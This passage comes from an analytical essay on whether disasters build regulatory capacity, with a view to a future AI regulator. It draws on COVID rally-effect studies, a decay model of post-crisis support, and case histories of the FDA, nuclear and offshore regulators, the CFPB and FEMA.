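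The best-known measurement for western Europe comes from *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020), which used a survey of 15 countries that ran from 2 March to 3 April 2020. Seven of those countries happened to go into lockdown during the survey, so the paper compares people who answered just before their country's lockdown with people who answered just after. The two groups were similar in age, education and political interest. Intentions to vote for the party of the prime minister or president were about 4 percentage points higher after a lockdown began, and trust in government and satisfaction with democracy were each higher by about 3 percent of the full response scale.

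Those effects are small compared with the American rally of 2001. They also leave out any support that built up before the lockdowns, since the comparison measures only the change when they began.

Bol and colleagues think voters were rewarding a policy that they judged necessary, and that the epidemic itself did not cause a rally. Their regression, leaving out personal characteristics and differences between countries, is

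$$y = \alpha + \beta L + \gamma D + \psi T$$

where $y$ is support, $L$ is 1 for people who answered after the lockdown began, $D$ is the number of deaths so far and $T$ is the number of days since the survey opened. They found that $\beta$ was positive while $\gamma$ and $\psi$ were not statistically different from zero. If fear of the virus were driving support, they argue, support should have risen with deaths or with time. School and workplace closures had no effect either. The announcement of a lockdown had a positive effect, but not a statistically significant one.

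The regression's weakness is that $T$ can capture only a straight-line trend. In March 2020 infections were growing exponentially, and if trust was also rising along a curve, a bend in that curve could show up as an effect of the lockdown. Schraff (2020), in *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic*, found this problem in a Dutch household survey from the same month. Once he allowed for curved time trends, the lockdown effect vanished, while rising infections had a robust effect on trust. People's views of the economy, which normally help predict their trust in institutions, also became less predictive as the virus spread. He concludes that frightened people rally around whatever institutions they have.

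Schraff's data cover a single country, so they do not refute the result for the other six. Studies of announcements in Denmark and the Netherlands have also found that lockdowns raised trust. On balance, though, the later evidence favours fear as the explanation. Hegewald and Schraff cite a finding that support for governments had already risen when the first lockdowns began abroad, before people's own governments had a policy to reward. Zoch and Wamsler (2024), in *From rally to reality*, report that a Dutch panel study found that fear of infection mattered more than containment measures. A government can do little to keep support that comes from fear once people calm down, but competent work might prolong support that comes from approval of a policy.

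The rise was also uneven. Hegewald and Schraff followed 1,832 Dutch people from before the pandemic into its first wave. The rally was strong among older people, who faced the greatest danger from the virus, and absent among the young. It was strongest among people on low incomes, supporters of populist parties and others who had started out with little trust. But Zoch and Wamsler cite an Italian study that found populists mostly didn't rally.

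In the United States, President Trump's own rally was small. Gallup measured his approval at 44 percent in early March 2020, 49 percent later that month and 43 percent by mid-April. The patriotic explanation can account for this because Americans were already divided over him, and Brody's can because leading Democrats attacked his handling of the virus from the start.

Some experiments even found that thinking about the crisis reduced trust. *Wind of Change?* surveyed people in Italy, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands in May and June 2020, and asked a random half of them about COVID-19 before asking about trust. The reminder severely reduced trust in both other people and institutions. *When Distrust Goes Viral* reports a similar experiment from June, in which trust in politicians, the media and the EU also fell. These results are not direct evidence against the rally in March, because the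 comparison group had lived through the pandemic too. The experiments measured the effect of thinking about the crisis after the first shock had passed. But they suggest that by early summer, attention to the pandemic was hurting governments in some of the countries where it had helped them in March.

### How quickly the pandemic rallies faded

Estimates of duration differ widely. Hegewald and Schraff say the pandemic rally was short-lived and disappeared as people got used to the virus. The Italian study found a strong but brief rise in trust in parties and parliament, and no rise for non-partisan or supranational institutions. The lack of a rise there is discouraging for regulators, which are usually meant to be non-partisan. Weinberg, a political scientist at Sheffield, found that trust in politicians in Britain declined during the pandemic, and that people became less likely to follow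 health rules as trust fell.

Germany is the main exception. Zoch and Wamsler used a panel of 21,001 people, interviewed twice before the pandemic and twice during it. They compared each person's answers over time, so the results can't be explained by more trusting people happening to answer the later surveys. Trust stayed above its earlier level throughout 2020 and into early 2021, then fell significantly in 2021 and 2022. Local infection rates made little difference, but stricter rules were associated with falling trust later in the pandemic. So even if Bol and colleagues are right that voters rewarded the first lockdowns, that reward did not last.

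Public support does not rise after every crisis. Zoch and Wamsler cite research showing that trust in national parliaments fell sharply across Europe during the recession that began in 2008, and that such damage can outlast the recession.

### From support to capacity

Higher approval gives a regulator new powers, staff or money only if a legislature passes a law or a budget while the extra support can still influence lawmakers. The numbers in the following example are invented.

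Suppose that 45 percent of voters favour a bill to create an AI inspectorate, that an AI disaster adds 20 points, and that the bill needs 50 percent to pass. If the added support has a half-life of $h$ months, support after $t$ months is

$$45 + 20 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

Assume a half-life of three months and a statute that takes nine. Three half-lives will have passed by the vote, and only an eighth of the 20 points remains. Support is 47.5 percent and the bill fails. It would have passed at any time in the first six months. A half-life of three months isn't far from Kernell's assumption, since a rally that shrinks evenly to nothing over five months is half gone after two and a half. But the American figures from 2001 imply a longer one, and Trump's rally of 2020 was over within weeks. The result is very sensitive to the choice:

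| Half-life | Points left after 6 weeks | After 9 months | After 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.1 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 3 months | 14.1 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 12 months | 18.3 | 11.9 | 8.9 |

A larger disaster helps the bill less than one might expect. If $S_0$ is the initial rise and $m$ is the number of extra points the bill needs, the time available is

$$t^* = h \log_2 \frac{S_0}{m}$$

Suppose support for a bill rises 20 points after a disaster, and the bill needs at least 5 of those points to pass. If the increase halves every three months, the bill's supporters have six months. Doubling the initial rise to 40 points would add only one half-life, giving them nine months, while doubling the half-life would give them twelve. Having a draft bill ready when the disaster happens could save more time than either change would add.

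The same calculation applies to funding. The legislature might rush the inspectorate's powers through in three months, when support is at 55 percent, but not vote on its regular budget until twelve months, when support is down to about 46 percent. The inspectorate could then have legal authority but too few inspectors to use it.

Real legislatures don't follow polls this closely. A well-organised minority can pass or block a bill whatever most voters think, and some laws pass long after the public has lost interest because a committee kept working on them. The example also treats the rally as support for the bill, but polls usually measure support for a leader. A president who opposes regulating AI could come out of a crisis more popular and better able to veto the bill.

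### When voters look for someone to blame

Rallies form most readily against a foreign enemy. Hegewald and Schraff note earlier research in which crises other than wars often produced no rally. But Lehrer's *Rallying around the leader in times of crises* cites rallies after natural disasters and epidemics, as well as rallies outside the United States. These accounts can both be right if rallies depend on whether people see the government as their protector or as part of the cause.

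Research on floods and storms shows that governments can gain support after a disaster they did not cause. Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011), in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, studied the 2002 Elbe flood, when the German government sent generous aid shortly before an election. The governing Social Democrats gained about 7 percentage points in the flooded areas. A quarter of that gain remained at the next election, three years later, and none remained by 2009. Voters' gratitude for the aid they received evidently lasted longer than most rallies do.

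*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with federal disaster spending and found that voters rewarded presidents for relief but not for preparedness. It also estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of later damage. An inspectorate is a form of preparedness, so after an AI disaster a government would probably earn more votes by compensating the victims than by hiring inspectors to prevent the next one.

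A natural disaster brings no rally if voters think the government handled it badly. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, and the federal response was slow. President Bush's approval had risen 39 points after the September 11 attacks four years earlier, but Gallup measured it in the 40s in the weeks before and after Katrina, with no lasting rise. An attack can also turn voters against a government. When bombs killed more than 190 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, the Spanish government blamed the Basque group ETA while evidence was accumulating against Islamist militants. The government lost an election three days after the bombings.

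An accident with a domestic technology draws more blame than a storm, because voters can hold officials responsible for allowing it as well as for the response. Suppose a company's AI model shuts down hospitals in its own country. There would be no foreign enemy to unite against, and the opposition would have no reason to keep quiet, since it could ask why the government let the company release the model. The government would also lack the information monopoly that Brody describes, because the company would hold most of the records. Public demand for regulation might still rise, but anger at the officials who would have to regulate would rise with it. A Swiss study of the pandemic, cited by Hegewald and Schraff, found that fear was associated with higher trust in political institutions and anger with lower trust.

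## How disasters produce new regulators

Legislatures sometimes give officials more power despite anger at them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may go on sale, gained its two most important powers after drug disasters. Carpenter and Sin (2007) observe in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that scholars now widely accept that regulatory laws follow tragedies and scandals. In this "tragedy narrative", a dramatic event shows people what an unregulated market can do, and elected officials respond to the outcry with a law. Its main rival is capture theory, in which industries obtain the regulation that suits them. The process is less automatic than the tragedy narrative makes it sound, because it can fail at several points between a disaster and the creation of a regulator.

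### From disaster to working agency

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the standard account in a 1984 book on why the US Congress takes up some issues and ignores others. He described three "streams" that run largely independently. The problem stream contains the troubles that compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of the party balance, interest groups' demands and the national mood as politicians perceive it. A policy window is a limited period when the politics are favourable and someone can join a problem to a ready proposal.

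A disaster can open a window for policy change by pushing a problem up the agenda. Kingdon called anything that does this a focusing event, including powerful symbols and politicians' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland proposed a narrower, testable definition. He requires an event to be sudden and fairly rare, and to cause harm or reveal the possibility of it. The harm must fall on an identifiable place or group, and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time as policymakers (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

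Disasters draw attention more easily than they change policy. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most such events change which issues dominate a field and can mobilise interest groups. But DeLeo and colleagues point out that many disasters never mobilise enough people to change policy, and that a single event tends not to create an opportunity for policy change unless people already have some experience of the problem. In a later conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Birkland argues that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but can't create a new policy by itself. Opponents can often defeat a bill by delaying it until alarm fades and people start to consider its costs.

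Kingdon's model also ends at the legislature, while a new regulator still has to get a head, hire staff, write rules and defend them in court. The chance that a disaster leads to a working regulator is therefore a product of several chances:

$$P(W) = P(A)\,P(S \mid A)\,P(W \mid S)$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a disaster has a 50 percent chance of opening a policy window, a statute then has a 30 percent chance of passing, and that statute has a 60 percent chance of producing a working regulator. The chance that the disaster leads to a working regulator is then 9 percent. If a finished bill raised the chance of a statute passing from 30 to 60 percent, the overall chance would double to 18 percent.

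### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths and the 1938 drug law

Under a 1906 law, the FDA could seize adulterated or misleadingly labelled medicines, but companies could sell a new drug without testing whether it was safe. In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, a senior official in the Department of Agriculture, won President Roosevelt's approval to replace the law. Soon after the new bill passed, David Cavers, a law professor who had helped write it, recounted its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. He calls the five-year struggle "a campaign of attrition" and admits to being a biased judge of it.

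Industry fought the bill on three main points. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing the same product in many places at once. Many advertisers preferred to answer to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could do little more than order them to stop running an ad. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead and arsenic, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's scientists on safe limits. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to restrict seizures. In 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise that would have given the FDA some control over advertising, which killed the bill for that Congress. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, but the House delayed acting on it.

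That autumn the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a successful new treatment for infections. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments. Many of the people it killed were children with sore throats. Cavers, writing soon afterwards, put the deaths at 73 or more, perhaps over 90. Later counts are higher, and *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) gives 105.

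The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains how thin the legal grounds were. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not, so the agency could seize it for misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to recover it. The agency already had capable staff in 1937 but lacked legal authority.

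Senator Royal Copeland, the bill's sponsor, responded with a separate short bill to ban interstate sale of any drug not generally recognised as safe until the government found it "not unsafe for use". A fuller version by Representative Virgil Chapman went into the main bill, which Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938. Most of the Act took effect a year later, but the new-drug section applied at once. That section turned the FDA from an agency that mainly confiscated bad drugs into one that evaluated new drugs before they went on sale.

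Ballentine says that the deaths hastened the law. Cavers, who had watched the whole fight over the bill, thought there was "seldom reason to doubt that some new law would be passed". He also gives evidence against the idea that a public outcry forced Congress to act. In five years the *New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the bill became law, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask about its progress.

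People knew about the deaths, though, and officials connected them to the bill. *Drugs that will take little lives* (Gaw, 2015) describes how the Secretary of Agriculture's report presented the disaster as avoidable and included a grieving mother's letter to Roosevelt with a photograph of her six-year-old daughter. Medical papers had already shown that the solvent was toxic, but Massengill's owner insisted that nobody could have foreseen the result. If he had been right, legislators would have had less reason to require tests.

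The deaths did much less to settle the old disputes. In January 1938, three months after the first reports, the House voted to leave drug advertising with the FTC, and that decision became law. On 1 June the House approved a court-review procedure so favourable to the apple growers that the Secretary of Agriculture said he would rather keep the 1906 law. House and Senate negotiators softened the procedure after protests from consumer groups and the American Medical Association's journal.

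The new-drug section is the strongest evidence of the disaster's influence. Cavers thought the deaths would quite possibly have happened even under the earlier versions of the bill. The drafters of 1933 had limited the agency to acting after the event, and he judged that a broader licensing system would have been politically impracticable. After the deaths, the Senate passed a form of licensing for new drugs without debate. The disaster probably brought forward a law that was coming anyway and added its most important section.

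### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The next major change also began with a stalled bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mostly about high prices, and by the summer of 1962 his colleagues had weakened his proposals considerably. Then Americans learned how close they had come to a thalidomide disaster. The drug, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in Europe. An American company had applied to sell it in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, repeatedly rejected the application as incomplete. As a graduate student in 1937, Kelsey had helped run the animal tests that identified the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide.

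Newspapers made Kelsey a heroine in July 1962, and Congress passed the drug amendments unanimously that autumn. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object within a set time. *New Rules for New Drugs* explains that after 1962 the FDA had to approve a drug before it could be sold. If a reviewer had no time to read an application, the drug now stayed off the market instead of going on sale by default.

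Congress also required companies to prove that their drugs worked, even though thalidomide was an effective sedative and the new requirements would not have prevented a similar tragedy. Kingdon's model explains the mismatch well. A window opened for drug safety, and Kefauver's side used it to pass the proposals they had ready.

The thalidomide episode gave the FDA legal authority and legitimacy. Its reputation improved because it had held back a drug that other countries' authorities had allowed. *New Rules for New Drugs* argues that the image of Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who withheld approval, sustained American drug regulation until the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, when patients demanded faster access to experimental treatments.

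The Cato Institute (2024), a free-market think tank, correctly objects that doctors in Germany and Australia, not the FDA, first noticed thalidomide's link with birth defects. But Kelsey had asked for better evidence of safety, and in early 1961 she saw a published report of nerve damage in patients. The 1938 law was meant to let a reviewer refuse a drug for lack of evidence without having to prove harm. The Cato Institute also says it knows of no published study showing that drugs are safer now than in the thalidomide era. If no such study exists, the evidence about what the law achieved is incomplete, but the FDA clearly became better able to keep untested drugs off the market.

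The amendments required the FDA to check whether drugs it had cleared as safe since 1938 were also effective, which meant reviewing more than 3,000 products. The agency had too few scientists for this work, so in 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences to convene panels of outside experts. The FDA was still completing the review in 1984.

### Three accidents compared

Nuclear power and offshore drilling are closer to the problem of a regulator that has already approved the technology before it fails. Three accidents in these industries had quite different results:

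| Accident | Powers | Staff | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Higher fines and many new safety rules | Moderate growth, with resident inspectors at every plant | Little change, since the regulator had been separate from nuclear promotion since 1975 |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | New safety rules, but no major safety statute | More inspectors, with continued trouble hiring engineers | Separation of safety from leasing and revenue |
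| Fukushima, 2011 | Power to apply new standards to old reactors | About 500 at first, about 1,000 after a merger in 2014 | A new commission outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power |

#### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A stuck valve let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut off the emergency supply. The plant released little radiation, but tens of thousands of people left the area. President Carter's commission of inquiry, led by John Kemeny, severely criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and recommended replacing its five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the five but gave the chairman more authority, particularly in an emergency. In 1980 Congress raised the maximum fine from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation per day, and the NRC imposed many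 new requirements on equipment, training and evacuation plans.

The industry also created its own regulator. Within nine months of the accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced engineers to inspect its members' plants and gives each plant a confidential grade. The industry's mutual insurer considers these grades when it sets premiums. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees explained that competitors agreed to this because the public was unlikely to distinguish between well-run and badly run utilities after another accident, so each company had an interest in the others' safety.

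INPO added expertise that the NRC would have struggled to hire, but it had limited power over a company that ignored it. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The owner replaced its senior management only after the NRC shut the plant down in 1987, having found that operators had been sleeping on duty. Self-regulation seems to have worked here because a government agency could close a plant. Counting INPO as state capacity would be a mistake, since the government doesn't control its inspectors or publish its grades.

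#### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) was responsible for drilling safety, but it also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars in royalties from them. Critics thought an agency with an interest in more drilling would be lenient about safety. Within a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the MMS to be broken up. By October 2011, one bureau managed leases, another enforced safety rules and a separate office collected the money.

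Salazar could act so quickly because he didn't need Congress, but without Congress he could not give the new safety bureau powers that the old agency had lacked. The House passed a broad offshore drilling bill in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it. The bureau did write stricter rules, including a major one on well control in 2016. The Trump administration loosened that rule in 2019 through a new regulation, which didn't need Congress either.

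The government found it harder to staff the offshore drilling regulator than to reorganize it. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, the Minerals Management Service had about 55 inspectors for roughly 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. The government hired more afterwards, but in 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Interior Department still had trouble hiring and keeping engineers because oil companies paid better.

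Christopher Carrigan, who studies regulatory agencies, disputes the reason for the break-up. In his 2017 book *Structured to Fail?*, he finds that separate offices within the MMS already handled royalties and safety, with little contact between them. He argues that the agency favoured drilling because Congress, successive presidents and much of the public wanted more domestic oil. He also warns that separating related functions makes them harder to coordinate. If he is right, the break-up separated the safety bureau from a revenue office that had little influence on it, and left it just as exposed to politicians who wanted oil. The old arrangement may still have done harm, since a conflict of interest at the top of an agency can affect budgets and priorities even if its offices have little contact.

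#### Fukushima

Japan made the largest institutional change of the three. Before the tsunami of March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, the nuclear safety agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulating and promoting it during their careers. A parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed the regulator's closeness to the electricity companies.

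After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan's government first proposed a new nuclear regulator under the Environment Ministry. The opposition wanted a commission that ministers could not instruct, and parliament largely adopted that model in June 2012. The Nuclear Regulation Authority opened that September, 18 months after the accident. Its founding law restricts staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, so they have less reason to please a future employer. The law also lets the Authority require existing reactors to meet new safety standards, a power its predecessor lacked.

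The Authority gained independence before it gained much new expertise, because most of its first staff came from the old agency. It added several hundred technical specialists in 2014, when it absorbed a government research body. It has used its powers: no Japanese reactor ran between September 2013 and August 2015, and in 2024 the Authority formally refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible active fault beneath it.

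The position of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority has weakened in one respect. A 2012 reform limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years. In 2023, after energy prices had risen sharply, parliament moved the decision on operating life to the economy ministry and let operators exclude years spent offline from the limit. The Authority still inspects ageing reactors. It approved the plan by four votes to one, and the dissenting commissioner said the change did not improve safety.

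#### What the differences have in common

*Policy Shock*, edited by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), compares regulatory responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises across industrialised democracies. It starts from the common observation that crises spur new regulation, and finds that the responses vary widely. Some governments make cosmetic changes that hide inaction, while others strengthen incentives, require more transparency, reorganise agencies or tighten standards. In the three cases above, the severity of the accident explains little of this variation. Three Mile Island released the least and killed nobody, yet it led to higher statutory fines and a permanent industry inspectorate. Deepwater Horizon caused one of the largest oil spills in history and led to a reorganisation without new statutory powers.

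Existing institutions probably explain more of the difference between the American and Japanese responses. The United States had already separated nuclear safety from nuclear promotion in 1975, so after Three Mile Island it could concentrate on inspections and rules. Japan had not separated them before Fukushima, so a major part of its response went into doing that.

### Disasters that produced no regulator

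All the cases so far are seriously flawed as evidence, because people remember them for the laws that followed. Suppose there were 200 serious disasters in fifty years, 18 of which each led to a new regulator, and two more regulators were created without a disaster. Then 90 percent of the new regulators followed a disaster, but only 9 percent of the disasters led to a new regulator. Only the second figure helps to predict whether the next disaster will lead to one.

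The drug law of 1938 is a useful comparison because several drugs had caused serious harm under the weak law before it. Ballentine quotes the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, who reminded the public in 1937 that dinitrophenol had killed or blinded many people and was still doing so. Cinchophen, a painkiller, had caused fatal liver damage. The FDA had assembled an exhibit of dangerous products, which a reporter named the "Chamber of Horrors". None of this led Congress to pass a safety requirement for new drugs.

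The law, the agency and the industry were the same in both cases, so the events themselves probably explain the different outcomes. Dinitrophenol caused harm gradually, in unconnected patients. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed its victims within weeks, with one product and one company to blame, much as Birkland's definition requires. A technology that causes harm slowly may therefore have to cause far more harm before a legislature acts.

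A sudden disaster does not always produce a new regulator. In April 2013 a fertiliser warehouse in the town of West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. It stored ammonium nitrate, which had caused an even worse explosion at Texas City in 1947. President Obama ordered a review, and the Environmental Protection Agency strengthened its accident-prevention rules in January 2017. The agency repealed most of the changes in 2019 and restored many of them in 2024, but it never added ammonium nitrate to the chemicals that the rules cover.

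DeLeo and colleagues give mass shootings in American schools as another example. These shootings are sudden and horrifying and reliably dominate the news, but they seldom change policy because each side fills the debate with its own explanation. Attention helps a bill most when its opponents have no competing explanation. The researchers add that a new statute is not evidence that a government has learned anything, since many such laws only give existing programmes more money.

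### Laws written in a hurry

A disaster may also produce a bad regulator. Roberta Romano, a professor at Yale Law School, makes this argument about finance in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012). Her "iron law" of financial regulation is that Congress passes major financial laws after a crisis, when it has to act before anyone understands what went wrong. Legislators then adopt proposals that advocates already have, whether or not those proposals address the cause. The mistakes persist because the American system makes laws hard to repeal.

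Romano's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which followed the crash of 2008. It required regulators to write nearly 400 rules, and they missed most of the deadlines. Congress passed it six months before its own commission of inquiry reported on the crisis. Romano recommends that such laws expire after a few years unless Congress renews them, and that agencies have wide power to grant exemptions in the meantime.

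In a 2012 article, John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, rejected the proposal to put expiry dates on financial rules passed after a crisis. He argued that investors and consumers are numerous and badly organised, while banks are few and always present in Washington. Only a crisis draws enough public attention to defeat the banks, and once that attention fades, the industry weakens the new rules through lobbying and delay. In his view, an expiry date would let the banks contest the rules again when they are most likely to win.

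Romano rightly worries about the quality of the law, and Coffee rightly worries about whether any law will pass. Expiry dates did help opponents of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers, but in that case the agencies held the power and the public needed a second chance to limit it. An expiry date for a financial regulator would more likely give that second chance to the firms it regulates.

The drug laws also complicate Romano's argument that haste and recycled proposals lead to bad laws. Copeland wrote the new-drug bill within weeks of the deaths, and its basic requirement has lasted almost ninety years. The 1962 requirement that drugs be proven effective was an existing proposal that did not fit the disaster, and it became a foundation of modern drug regulation, although critics argue that it delays useful medicines. The 1938 law benefited from an established agency whose staff had spent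 years learning where the old law failed. A legislature that creates a new agency after a new kind of accident has no such staff to rely on.

Legislators could partly remedy this by granting powers quickly and leaving the technical detail for later. That would reduce the risk of writing a mistaken diagnosis into statute. But it would also postpone the hardest decisions until, as Coffee predicts, the industry is still paying attention but the public is not.

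### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, proposed a federal regulator for consumer loans in 2007, a year before the financial crash. She asked why the government checked toasters for safety but not mortgages. The crash made such an agency politically possible, and the Dodd-Frank Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to supervise mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans, work that seven federal agencies had previously shared.

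The designers of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau expected the financial industry to try to weaken it, and they tried to protect it in two ways. The president could dismiss its director only for misconduct or neglect. Its money came from the Federal Reserve, up to 12 percent of the Fed's operating expenses, so Congress could not cut its funding through the annual budget.

The CFPB faced its first attack in May 2011, two months before it opened, when 44 Republican senators said they would block any director unless Congress changed the agency's design. Without a director, the agency couldn't use all its powers over non-bank lenders. It got a temporary director in January 2012 and a confirmed one in July 2013, three years after the statute passed. By the end of 2024 it had about 1,700 staff, and it said its work had obtained around $20 billion for consumers.

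In 2020 the Supreme Court removed one of the protections by ruling that the president must be free to dismiss the director. In 2024 it upheld the other, the funding arrangement, by seven votes to two. But the two protections had depended on each other. Under the statute, the Fed transfers whatever amount the director considers reasonably necessary, so a president who could replace the director could now also cut off the funding.

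President Trump dismissed the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in February 2025 and made his budget chief, Russell Vought, the acting head. Vought told the staff to stop nearly all their work and told the Fed that the agency needed no new funds for the coming quarter. In April the administration tried to dismiss almost 1,500 employees, which would have left about 200. Federal judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked the dismissals. In July Congress cut the agency's funding limit from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Fed's expenses.

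An appeals panel sided with the administration in August, but in December the full court set that decision aside and agreed to rehear the case. By then the Justice Department was arguing that the Fed could not legally fund the CFPB at all, because the Fed had been running at a loss and so had no earnings to transfer. Jackson rejected the argument on 30 December. In January 2026 Vought requested $145 million from the Fed. The CFPB entered its fifteenth year with its statute largely intact and most of its employees still on the payroll, but its head had said he wanted to close it.

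The FDA's power over new drugs has lasted far longer than the CFPB's power over lenders, perhaps partly because different groups benefit. Drug companies complain about the cost of approval, but approval also reassures doctors and keeps untested competitors out of the market, so established firms have a reason to defend the system. Most lenders gain little from being supervised. Borrowers do benefit from the CFPB, but each may save a few hundred dollars and has little reason to organise in its defence. If Novak is right that organised beneficiaries keep emergency measures in place, the CFPB was vulnerable from the start, however carefully Congress had protected its budget.

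## How crises drain expertise from agencies

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's statute stayed in force while an administration tried to dismiss most of the agency's staff. A crisis can also cause an agency to lose experts, even when nobody wants them to leave. Politicians may reorganise the agency around the latest threat, exhausted staff may leave, or new jobs funded by emergency money may end when the money runs out. All three have happened at US agencies since 2001, though it is often hard to tell how much of the loss the crisis caused.

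### FEMA's recovery in the 1990s

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates federal help before and after disasters. President Carter created it in 1979 by combining programmes from several departments, some for storms and floods and others for nuclear war. The political scientist Patrick Roberts, in *Private Choices, Public Harms*, describes years of conflict between the two groups. By the end of Carter's term the agency had 31 political appointees for about 3,000 employees, one of the highest ratios in government, and a House committee called it a "federal turkey farm". In 1989 Hurricane Hugo and a California earthquake brought in more applications for aid than FEMA could handle. Its advanced computer system would have helped, but political executives reserved it for national security.

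FEMA's response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 was so slow that President George H. W. Bush sent nearly 20,000 troops to Florida. The National Academy of Public Administration reviewed the agency, called it "a patient in triage" (quoted in *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina*, 2006), and told the president and Congress to treat it or let it die.

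President Clinton chose James Lee Witt, who had run emergency services in Arkansas, to direct FEMA. Witt shrank the national security division, cut the number of security clearances by 40 percent and abolished ten political posts. Emergency managers by then had their own conferences and degree courses, and Witt adopted their idea of "all hazards" planning, which favours plans and equipment that work in many kinds of disaster. According to the Mercatus Center's *Learning from the Leaders*, FEMA took an average of 20 days to get relief cheques to disaster victims in 1992 and 8 days in 1998.

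### The move into Homeland Security

A year before Hurricane Katrina, Roberts (2004) argued in *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003* that FEMA's good reputation for handling storms and floods had let it keep its mission after the September 11 attacks, while other agencies in the new Department of Homeland Security were overhauled. The White House and FEMA's leaders had started planning a new approach to disasters with counterterrorism as a priority, but then dropped it.

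Roberts measured FEMA's good reputation partly by counting newspaper editorials, and warned that they show how an agency appears rather than how well it performs. From 1995 to 2002, every editorial that mentioned FEMA in major newspapers was positive or neutral. Yet in his later account, Roberts concludes that FEMA's capacity had deteriorated by 2005. The agency apparently still had legitimacy while it was losing expertise.

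FEMA joined the Department of Homeland Security in March 2003, along with 21 other agencies. The first secretary, Tom Ridge, wanted FEMA to respond to disasters and help with recovery, but no longer to prepare for them. His aides argued that preparedness in an age of terrorism needed a law-enforcement component. Ridge moved FEMA's preparedness grants to an office that had come from the Justice Department. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, had warned him that this would "shatter agency morale" and cut the responders off from the local governments they were supposed to help. In July 2005 Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, announced that he would move the rest of FEMA's preparedness work. That change took effect in October, too late to affect the response to Katrina in August.

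The grants favored preparation for terrorism. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the House report on Hurricane Katrina, gives examples from the Gulf states. Alabama took part in about 50 emergency exercises a year, and its officials said federal rules required nearly all of them to include a terrorism scenario. New Orleans's homeland security director asked to buy some cheap flat-bottomed boats for flood rescues, but the request was refused.

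But much of the money bought equipment that would help in either kind of emergency. In 2004 the grants paid for more than $1 billion of such equipment, mostly radios and other communications gear. The Government Accountability Office judged that 30 of the 36 capabilities the department wanted local responders to have would also be useful in natural disasters.

### What FEMA had lost by 2005

The damage was greater inside FEMA. When Katrina struck, about 500 of its roughly 2,500 positions were vacant, and eight of its ten regional offices had only acting directors. The heads of its preparedness, response and recovery divisions had all left since 2003. Its purchasing office had 36 employees, though it was authorized to have 55. A department review earlier in 2005 had concluded that the office needed 95 to 125 to handle a normal year's workload.

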